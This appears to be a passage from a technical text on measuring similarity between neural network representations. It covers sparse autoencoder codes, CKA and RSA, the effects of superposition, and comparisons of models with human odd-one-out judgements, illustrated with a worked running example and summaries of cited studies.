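For sparse codes, the two simplest measures are cosine similarity and the Jaccard index:

cos(z, z′) = z·z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

J(z, z′) = (number of latents active in both) / (number active in at least one).

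The cosine depends on how strongly each latent is active relative to the others, while the Jaccard index depends only on which latents are active. Latent activations are never negative, so both measures run from 0 to 1 and can't show that two inputs are opposites. Both also leave out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

The following table compares all pairs of inputs in the running example, using the true feature values as codes. The probe is the logistic regression probe for feature 1. The attribution column uses the single class from the atlas example, for which D has an attribution of 1 and the other inputs have 0.

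| Pair | Shared feature | Activation cosine | Probe distance | Attribution distance | Code cosine | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | none | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | none | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| B and C | none | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| C and D | none | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

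C and D are exact opposites in activation space, but their codes are unrelated. The codes are a better measure of which features the inputs share, while the activations are a better measure of what a neuron in the next layer receives, because its weighted sum for C is always the negative of its weighted sum for D.

B and C are identical under the probe, while A, B and C are all identical under the class attribution. A and D have similar activations and codes but dissimilar attributions.

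The one-step encoder gives D the code (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Both latents are half as strong, so the cosine and the Jaccard index stay the same. An encoder that missed one of the latents would change both measures.

Researchers can test which differences a measure responds to by changing one property of a real text at a time. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this by applying the Jaccard index to pairs of texts. One pair is the same Serbian text in Cyrillic and Latin script, another is the same content in Serbian and Russian, and a third is an English text and a paraphrase.

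### From tokens to whole texts

In a language model, each token has its own sparse code, so comparing whole texts requires combining these codes. Researchers can take each latent's maximum activation over all tokens (max-pooling), add up its activations (sum-pooling), or use only the final token's code.

Pooling discards the order of the tokens and which features occurred on the same token. Suppose one text has two tokens with the codes of A and B, and another has two tokens that both have D's code. Max-pooling gives (1, 1, 0) for both texts. Sum-pooling gives (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0), which have a cosine of 1. Both methods therefore treat the texts as identical under cosine similarity, even though features 1 and 2 never occur on the same token in the first text and always do in the second.

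Max-pooling has a further problem with long texts, because more and more latents are active at least once. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) warns that the set of active latents can approach the whole dictionary. The paper instead matches each token in one text with the token in the other text that shares the most active latents, then averages the number of shared latents:

s(u, v) = average over tokens i in u of [maximum over tokens j in v of |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ|],

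where Sᵢ is the set of latents active on token i. In the example, the text with A and B scores 1 against the text with two D's, while the text with two D's scores 2 against itself. The method also shows which tokens make two texts similar. The paper's evidence that it produces meaningful groups is qualitative.

### Giving rare latents more weight

Some latents are active on almost every input and can make all inputs seem similar. If the running example had a fourth latent active at strength 3 on all four inputs, all the code cosines would lie between 0.86 and 0.95. Even C and D would have a cosine of 0.86.

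Search engines have long had the same problem with common words such as "the". The usual solution is to multiply each word by its inverse document frequency, which for latents becomes

idfᵢ = log(N / (1 + nᵢ)),

where N is the number of inputs in a reference sample and nᵢ is the number on which latent i is active. Negative values become zero. The fourth latent therefore gets a weight of zero, and C and D are unrelated again.

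Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tested how much this weighting matters by using it to match equivalent items in different formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof-checking programs. They scored the matches by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right match comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The table gives some results for Gemma-2-9B.

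| Task | Activations | Activations, common direction removed | Codes, unweighted | Codes, weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.151 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Chinese terms to English terms | 0.650 | 0.760 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Mouse anatomy to human anatomy | 0.812 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.886 |

Sparse codes without the weighting did worse than the activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and barely better in the other three. Weighted sparse codes did better than the activations on every task. Random dictionaries with the same weighting did worse than the activations, so the learned directions were necessary too.

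The advantage over activations has simpler explanations on some tasks. Activation vectors usually share a large common component, which raises the cosine similarity between all of them. Subtracting the average vector and removing the main direction of variation matched the weighted codes on the Chinese terms but didn't help with the theorems. For theorems, comparing the text by its words or letters scored 0.741 and 0.615, well above the activations. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained for search, scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the theorem tasks, although Yang and colleagues suspect it may have been trained on them.

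The cosine between two sparse codes is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can see what makes two inputs similar. In one example, the right match for a class called "trainstation" was "RailwayStation", and two latents for railroads and stations contributed 93% of their similarity. Ranking by similarity between activations instead put a class for automobile engines first and "RailwayStation" fifth, without showing why.

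### Comparing only chosen latents

A researcher can also choose a set of latents K and calculate the cosine similarity or Jaccard index from those alone. This resembles choosing a set of probes, but it requires only labels for the latents, not labeled examples. In the running example, keeping only latent 1 gives A and D a Jaccard index of 1. B and C have no active latents left, so their similarity is undefined unless the researcher adopts a rule for empty codes.

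Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* to sort documents by properties other than their subject. They ran every text, whatever its source, through Llama 3.3 70B and max-pooled the codes from an autoencoder with 65,536 latents. To cluster the texts, they recorded only which latents were active, calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of texts, and applied spectral clustering, which groups similar items together.

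In one experiment they clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. They kept the 500 latents whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". The resulting groups differed in how the solutions were written:

- procedures that use words such as "First" and "Then"
- explanations that use connecting words such as "so" and "since"
- direct calculations

Ordinary text embeddings, vectors from models trained to place similar texts close together, instead produced groups about time and speed, money, and counting objects. An embedding model that accepts instructions did too, even when the researchers told it to represent the reasoning style.

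The groups based on sparse codes were less clear-cut than those based on ordinary embeddings. A language model assigned solutions to groups using only the groups' descriptions. It put 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions back in their original groups for the three groups based on sparse codes, compared with 42%, 94% and 98% for those based on ordinary embeddings. This may be because reasoning style is harder to describe than subject matter. In the space of ordinary embeddings, the style groups were only slightly tighter than random groups, so those embeddings contained little sign of them.

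A separate test used 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. Sparse codes separated the paragraphs by each property more precisely than the embeddings did. Because the correct groups were known, this is stronger evidence than the mathematics example, although artificial paragraphs probably differ more clearly than real ones.

### Searching for a property

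Jiang and colleagues also used the codes to find texts with a stated property. They selected latents whose labels resembled the query, had a language model rank them by relevance, and scored each document by a weighted sum of those latents' activations. This score is effectively a linear probe on the sparse code, with weights derived from the latents' labels instead of training examples.

For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about a loop, while sparse codes returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections of 10,000 texts each, sparse codes generally matched or beat the other methods. They did best on chatbot conversations and similar texts, which resemble the data used to train the autoencoder. Combining them with the best embedding method gave better results than either alone.

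The researchers warn that sparse autoencoders, unlike ordinary embeddings, are not trained to give similar texts similar codes. The successes mainly show that a researcher can select a useful part of the code, not that the full code is a good general measure of similarity.

### Latents as vocabulary terms

Search engines can also treat each latent as if it were a word. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained autoencoders on the token vectors of language models built for search. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token, and learned only from ordinary web text. The researchers then scored documents with BM25, a classic formula for word-based search:

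score(q, d) = Σᵢ qᵢ · idfᵢ · fᵢ(k₁ + 1) / (fᵢ + k₁K).

Here qᵢ and fᵢ are the strengths of latent i in the query and the document, after sum-pooling and, by default, taking the square root. K is larger for longer documents, so they don't score well just because they contain more tokens. The constant k₁ determines how quickly repeated activations stop adding to the score. Swapping the query and the document changes the result, so the score measures relevance rather than symmetric similarity.

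BM25 is designed for natural language, in which a few terms are very common and many are rare. The latents had roughly this distribution, which may explain why the formula works for them. Max-pooling consistently performed slightly worse than sum-pooling, perhaps because it discards repeated activations.

The researchers tested three search models on 15 collections. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

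| Search model | Its usual scoring | BM25 on its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, one vector per text | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic, one vector per text | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The latents improved Contriever's results, barely changed Nomic's, and worsened those of GTE-ModernColBERT, which already compares texts token by token. Part of Contriever's gain may therefore come from using every token's vector instead of one vector for the whole text, as with max-pooled codes in the probing studies.

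A test designed to be hard for single vectors supports the same conclusion. Contriever found 2.7% of the relevant documents in its first 20 results with its usual scoring and 51% with its latents. GTE-ModernColBERT found 86% with its usual scoring and 83% with its latents, while ordinary word search found 95%.

An autoencoder can make a similarity structure easier to use, but it's unlikely to create a good one from activations that don't support it. The same method applied to BERT, without any training for search, scored only 0.245 on the 15 collections.

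### How faults in the dictionary distort similarity

All these measures treat each latent as a separate concept, so errors in the dictionary change which inputs seem alike. Suppose feature 1 is split between two latents, one active on A and the other on D. The codes of A and D then share no latents, and their cosine falls from 0.71 to 0, although both inputs contain feature 1. Larger dictionaries, which tend to have more specific latents, can therefore make related inputs seem less similar.

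Curved concepts can produce the same effect. If seven latents each represent one day of the week, any two different days have a code similarity of 0, so the similarities don't reflect the order of the days. If the days' activations are evenly spaced around a circle centered at the origin, they preserve this order, with a cosine of 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday and −0.90 between Monday and Thursday.

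Absorption also removes overlap between inputs. When the latent for "Lily" absorbs part of the latent for female words, a text about Lily can lose its overlap with other texts about women. Weighting latents by rarity may make this worse, since it gives the "Lily" latent more weight than the general one.

Duplicate latents have the opposite effect. If two latents both represent feature 1, the Jaccard index for A and D rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while the index for B and D falls from 0.5 to 0.33. D now seems more like A than B only because the dictionary counts feature 1 twice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) looks for possible duplicates by measuring how much the sets of inputs that activate two latents overlap. In one type of autoencoder, about 1,700 latents for the image model CLIP and 700 for DINO overlapped by more than half with their closest relative.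 According to the paper, redundant latents are hard to distinguish from merely similar ones.

One possible correction is to count latents as related if their dictionary directions are similar. If the columns of a matrix V are the dictionary directions, the adjusted inner product is zᵀVᵀVz′. Vz is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation vector, apart from an offset, so this is the inner product of the two reconstructions. It would link the two halves of a split feature, but it would also restore the interference and make C and D opposites again. Grouping latents that tend to be active on the same inputs avoids this problem, but it may fail to link split latents if they are rarely active together.

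If a feature has no latent, inputs that differ only in that feature can receive the same code. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to find differences between two image collections. Because of this problem, it adds a second method that doesn't need the dictionary. This method trains a classifier on the original image embeddings to tell the collections apart, picks the most characteristic images from each, and has other models describe how they differ.

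The loss of information can be measured when the original embeddings already work well for search. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, replaced a search model's embeddings with an autoencoder's reconstructions. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.411 to 0.328 with 32 active latents and to 0.371 with 128. But the latents were harder to interpret when more were active. When a language model had to pick out the one passage in ten that did not activate a latent, its accuracy was 86% with 32 active latents and 76% with 128.

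## Comparing similarity structures across models and with human judgements

Two networks may produce activation vectors of different lengths for the same photograph. Even if the lengths match, the first neuron of one network has no particular relation to the first neuron of the other, so subtracting one vector from the other is meaningless. A similarity matrix avoids this problem because its rows and columns stand for inputs, not neurons. If two networks process the same inputs, each entry in one matrix corresponds to an entry in the other. Researchers can therefore compare two networks, or a network and a group of people, by comparing their matrices.

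### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain regions, people and species. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher presents the same inputs to both systems.
2. For each system, the researcher calculates the similarity of every pair of inputs, for example as an inner product. The results form two matrices, K and L.
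3. The researcher lists the entries above the diagonal of K and the matching entries of L. The entries below the diagonal only repeat them.
4. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists.

We call the original layer in the running example the triangle network. A second network, the opposites network, has the same three features but stores them in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so features 1 and 3 point in opposite directions. The inner products for the four inputs are as follows.

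| Pair | Triangle network | Opposites network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | −0.5 | −1 |
| A and D | 0.5 | 1 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.5 | 1 |
| C and D | −1 | −1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.91. Both networks have the same features, with the same values on every input, and the sparsest nonnegative code recovers those values in both. The correlation is below 1 only because the networks arrange their feature directions differently.

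### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a related score for neural networks called centered kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher first subtracts each neuron's average activation over all the inputs. If X and Y contain the resulting vectors for the two networks, with one row per input, the matrices of inner products are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The linear version of CKA is

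CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

This measure is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, each flattened into one long list. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, unlike RSA, includes the diagonal. It is 0.93 for the triangle and opposites networks.

Rotating a network's activation space or multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, even if the next layer's weights compensate for the stretch. Kornblith and colleagues accepted this because a score unchanged by every invertible transformation would be the same for nearly all networks when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In that case, an invertible matrix can turn almost any set of activation vectors into any other. They also argued that the relative amount of variation along each direction matters, since the activations of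 networks trained from different random weights vary most along similar directions.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on ten image classifiers that had the same design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Predicting one layer's activations from another's by linear regression identified it 45.4% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of neurons that correlate most strongly between two networks, identified it at most 10.6% of the time in its basic versions. The differences were much smaller for transformers, where all the methods did reasonably well.

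CKA also revealed wasted layers. In a network eight times as deep as the original, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Linear probes supported this finding, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### CKA as an average over many probes

That match between CKA and probes has a mathematical basis. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA equals the average agreement between two networks' best linear read-outs over a range of tasks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

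In their setting, a task is a list t of target values, one for each of N inputs. The best read-out of the first network is the weight vector w that maximizes

(1/N) t·(Xw) − (b/2)‖w‖².

The first term rewards scores that agree with the targets, and the second penalizes large weights. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = Xᵀt/(bN). The read-out's scores on the inputs are Xw, which equals Kt apart from a constant factor. The second network's scores are Lt in the same way.
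2. The agreement between the two read-outs is the inner product of their scores, (Kt)·(Lt) = Σᵢⱼ (KL)ᵢⱼ tᵢtⱼ.
3. Averaging over tasks replaces each product tᵢtⱼ with its average. If that average is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, only the diagonal of KL remains, and its sum is Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ.

This is the numerator of CKA. The denominator comes from each network's average agreement with itself.

The main assumption about the tasks, made in the third step, is that the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. A task's target for one photograph of a dog then doesn't help predict its target for another. Concepts that interest people rarely fit this assumption, because similar inputs usually get similar labels. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula, which puts the matrix of average products tᵢtⱼ between K and L. Researchers could use it to give more weight to realistic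 tasks, but the result would no longer be ordinary CKA.

For a yes-or-no label, Xᵀt points in the same direction as μ₁ − μ₀, so the read-out in this derivation is the difference-of-means probe. Its scores depend on the activations only through the similarity matrix K, which therefore summarizes the scores such a probe would give these inputs for any choice of labels. Other probes lead to other measures. For example, penalizing the spread of the scores instead of the size of the weights leads to a version of CCA.

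An average can hide disagreement about a particular concept. In the running example, the difference-of-means probe for feature 1 gives A, B, C and D the scores 1.25, −0.25, −1 and 1 in the triangle network, and 1.5, 0, −1.5 and 1.5 in the opposites network. These scores have a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for feature 2. Harvey and colleagues also show that the highest and lowest possible agreement on a task are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2. A researcher who cares about one concept would learn more by comparing the two networks' probes for it than by computing CKA.

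The result also covers only regression on a fixed set of inputs. Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers such as logistic regression to future work, and the proof does not guarantee that two networks will agree on new kinds of input.

### How superposition lowers the scores

The triangle and opposites networks scored below 1 despite having the same features, and this effect can be much larger. Liu and colleagues analyzed two networks that store the same features in different directions. With many inputs, both RSA and linear CKA approach

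Σᵢⱼ GᵢⱼHᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ²),

where G and H are the two networks' matrices of inner products between feature directions. The feature values do not appear in this formula at all. For the triangle and opposites networks it gives 0.84.

The formula also predicts the score for two networks that pack the same m features into d neurons at random and independently of each other. If every coordinate of a feature direction has variance 1, each diagonal entry of G and H is about d, and each of the roughly m² other entries is a random number of typical size √d. The diagonals agree and contribute about md² to the numerator. The other entries are unrelated in the two networks, so their products cancel on average. In the denominator nothing cancels, and the total is about md² + m²d. The score is therefore about

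md² / (md² + m²d) = d/(d + m).

With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, the similarity score is 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09. Someone who saw it would probably conclude that the networks have little in common, although they have exactly the same features. If the features are sparse enough, compressed sensing can recover all of them from either network.

With 2,000 neurons, the predicted score rises to 0.17. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why larger models tend to have more similar activations, as Kornblith and colleagues found when they widened their networks. Alternatively, larger models may actually learn more of the same features, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

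The prediction depends on several assumptions:

- Activations are exact weighted sums of feature directions.
- Feature values are centered, equally variable and uncorrelated with one another.
- The two networks choose their feature directions independently.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for networks with the same design and training data. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, CKA approached 1 as the networks became wider. Independent random packing can't produce such scores in superposition, where features outnumber neurons, because d/(d + m) is then below 0.5. Those networks must have had related packings or activations dominated by a few shared directions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover networks with similar built-in tendencies, and that some visual features are strikingly consistent across animals.

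### When fewer shared features give a higher score

Superposition can also reverse the ranking of network pairs by similarity. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 1,000 features each and varied the share of features they had in common from 70% to 100%. They kept the first network's size fixed and compressed the second to different degrees. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored as more similar than a pair with identical features whose second network was more compressed.

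In the running example, a network that lacks a feature scores as more similar to the reference network than one that has them all. The reference network has three neurons, one for each feature. The opposites network has all three features but squeezes them into two dimensions, and the formula above gives it a score of 3/√(3 × 5) = 0.77. Another network stores only features 1 and 2, at right angles, and its score is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

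A ranking of models by RSA or CKA is therefore weak evidence about which of them share more features, especially if they differ in size. It is better evidence about how similarly a linear read-out would work on them.

### Comparing sparse codes instead of activations

If packing causes the low scores, comparing recovered features should raise them. Liu and colleagues first trained autoencoders with access to the true feature values, which is possible only with artificial data. The recovered features agreed almost perfectly across networks when each network had enough neurons for recovery. Under the same condition, autoencoders trained only on activations restored most, but not all, of the lost agreement.

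This test favored the autoencoders, which had exactly as many latents as there were features (1,024) and as many active latents as active features (32 or 64). Researchers don't know either number for a real model. The test also measured agreement by linear regression, which can succeed even if the two dictionaries use different directions. This is less demanding than matching individual latents across training runs, where autoencoders often disagree.

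*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses a stricter comparison, which pairs similar neurons from two networks and averages the correlations across pairs. Superposition lowers this score too. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and its best match in the other responds equally to that feature and two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

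One study trained pairs of small networks to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a close match in the other network. Comparing sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons sharply raised the similarity score for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common.

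The results for full-sized image models were also mixed. Latents matched better than neurons in both layers tested of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet-50, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet-50. With linear regression, one model's latents generally predicted the other model's neurons better than its own neurons did. Predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect this is because the errors of two imperfect autoencoders add up.

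Longon and colleagues also predicted brain activity in people looking at photographs. Using autoencoder latents instead of neurons improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer in one person, and three others showed similar patterns. This is useful evidence because the autoencoders had no access to brain data. They caution that the autoencoders may have built new representations instead of separating features that were already there.

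### Why higher agreement between codes need not mean shared features

Liu and colleagues also tested the image models DINO and CLIP, using 630 pairs of layers. For most pairs, a linear function predicted one layer's activations better from the other layer's sparse code than from the other layer's activations. They consider this consistent with superposition in real models.

The training method could also explain this result. The two autoencoders in each pair were trained together, with a loss that rewarded each code for reconstructing both layers' activations. This trained the codes to do what the test measured, while the raw activations had no such training. Testing on new images rules out simple memorization but doesn't remove this advantage.

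Each code also had twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, and choosing the active latents is a nonlinear step. A linear function of the code can therefore express relationships that a linear function of the activations can't. If one network computes a property as a nonlinear function of two features and another stores it directly, a large enough set of nonlinear latents from the first could help predict the property in the second, even though the first has no feature for it. Untrained autoencoders of the same size, which Longon and colleagues used as a control, would help measure this effect. Training the two autoencoders separately would remove the first problem.

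### Similar read-outs from different neurons

Two networks can also score almost 1 and still work differently inside. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an extra loss that pushed neurons to specialize in one digit each. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. They compared both groups with normally trained networks.

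| Measure | Normal networks | Networks with specialized neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how neurons are organized | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The third measure treats each neuron as a point, located by its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes these points form. It dropped by almost half, while RSA and CKA did not change significantly. The specialized networks also used more separate groups of neurons for different digits and performed slightly worse on blurred images.

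Part of this result follows from the definition of CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that rotation does not change, and a rotation can turn specialized neurons into ones that respond to several features. The experiment also shows that an extra training loss can change how specialized neurons are with almost no change in accuracy, and that such differences can accompany different behavior on unusual inputs. However, the difference in behavior was small, and the blurred digits were not among the inputs used for the similarity matrices.

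Bertram and colleagues still recommend RSA and CKA for comparing what researchers can read from two networks, but recommend a separate measure for comparing how the neurons are organized. The distinction matters when researchers want to transfer an explanation from one model to another. A high CKA suggests that probes for the same concept will give similar scores in both models, but it doesn't show that the same neurons or steps produce those scores.

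Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that this gap closes under some conditions. They consider two networks whose activations in two neighboring layers match up to a linear map plus an offset. A ReLU neuron has a bend where its input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map can't remove a bend. If the neuron's inputs cross zero and the next layer uses the neuron, the other network must therefore have a matching neuron, apart from scale. The theorem applies fully to networks with no more neurons than a hard task requires. Classifying digits is easy, and the networks in Bertram and colleagues' experiment probably had more neurons than they needed, so the two results are compatible. It is unknown how closely large models meet the theorem's conditions.

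### Testing a network with odd-one-out questions

Psychologists often measure human similarity judgements by showing people three images and asking which is the odd one out. The answer implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Psychologists use this method because people have no activation vectors that a researcher can put into a matrix, and because people vary in how they use numerical rating scales.

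A researcher can answer the same question for a network by looking up the similarities of the three pairs in its similarity matrix. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. For inputs A, C and D in the triangle network, the inner products are −0.5 for A and C, 0.5 for A and D, and −1 for C and D. A and D are the most similar pair, so C is the odd one out. Researchers can test any similarity structure this way, including one based on sparse codes or probe scores.

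Some studies also need probabilities. With S for similarity, *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* uses the rule

p(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)],

where a smaller T makes the choice more certain. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) applies it to choices by people about images. In the example, T = 1 gives C a probability of 63%.

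### How closely image models match people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used odd-one-out questions to test image models. They collected a dataset, Levels, with three kinds of question. Some used images from broadly different categories, some used images from one category, and others tested whether a model separated one category from another. The correct answer was the one most people chose, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

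They then trained the models to answer more like people. They first used THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects, to fit a linear transformation, with an offset, to the activations of one large image model. This resembles fitting a structural probe. The transformed model reached 61.7% on THINGS, where disagreement between people limits the score to an estimated 66.7%. It then answered 10 million questions about new images, and the researchers trained other models on those answers.

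| Images compared | Original models | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were good at separating categories, and the best of them matched the majority more often than individual people did. They did much worse with broadly different categories, where the weakest model was barely better than guessing. In one ordinary image classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After further training, the lizards were closer to other animals.

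Models can score above the level of agreement among people because the test compares them with the majority. Someone who always gave the most common answer would also agree with the majority more often than a typical person does.

The new similarity structure also helped with other tasks. When the models classified images from a single labeled example per class, training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models often get wrong. Training made the models' uncertainty more like people's as well. For broadly different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

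### What the human comparison leaves out

An original model can get a low score even if its activations contain the information people use. The inner product gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and these may reflect texture more than meaning. The linear transformation can give more weight to other directions, as a probe can. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to test the similarities between the network's original activations or those a linear transformation could produce from them.

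Fitting a transformation of a network's representations to human judgements can make quite different models match the same answers well, because a transformation of a layer with 1,000 neurons can have a million adjustable weights. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* examines this problem, in which the model that fits people's choices best isn't the right one. Testing without any fitting avoids the problem, but the result then depends on how the network scales the directions in its representation space.

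*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) adapts the method to text. People chose which of two words was more similar to a third. The model's choice was the word whose activation vector had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's. Repeating this for different layers and components shows where a language model's similarities most closely match human judgements.

No fixed similarity matrix can match people completely, because their judgements depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes Tversky's finding that people's judgements can also be asymmetric, so that they rate A as more similar to B than B is to A. Inner products, cosines and Euclidean distances are all symmetric. Nosofsky later showed that distances can still predict people's judgements well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. In the running example, that would mean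 giving more weight to feature 1 in some comparisons and to feature 2 in others. Muttenthaler and colleagues' models do not adjust to context in this way, and the researchers add that similarity judgements may also differ between individuals and cultures.
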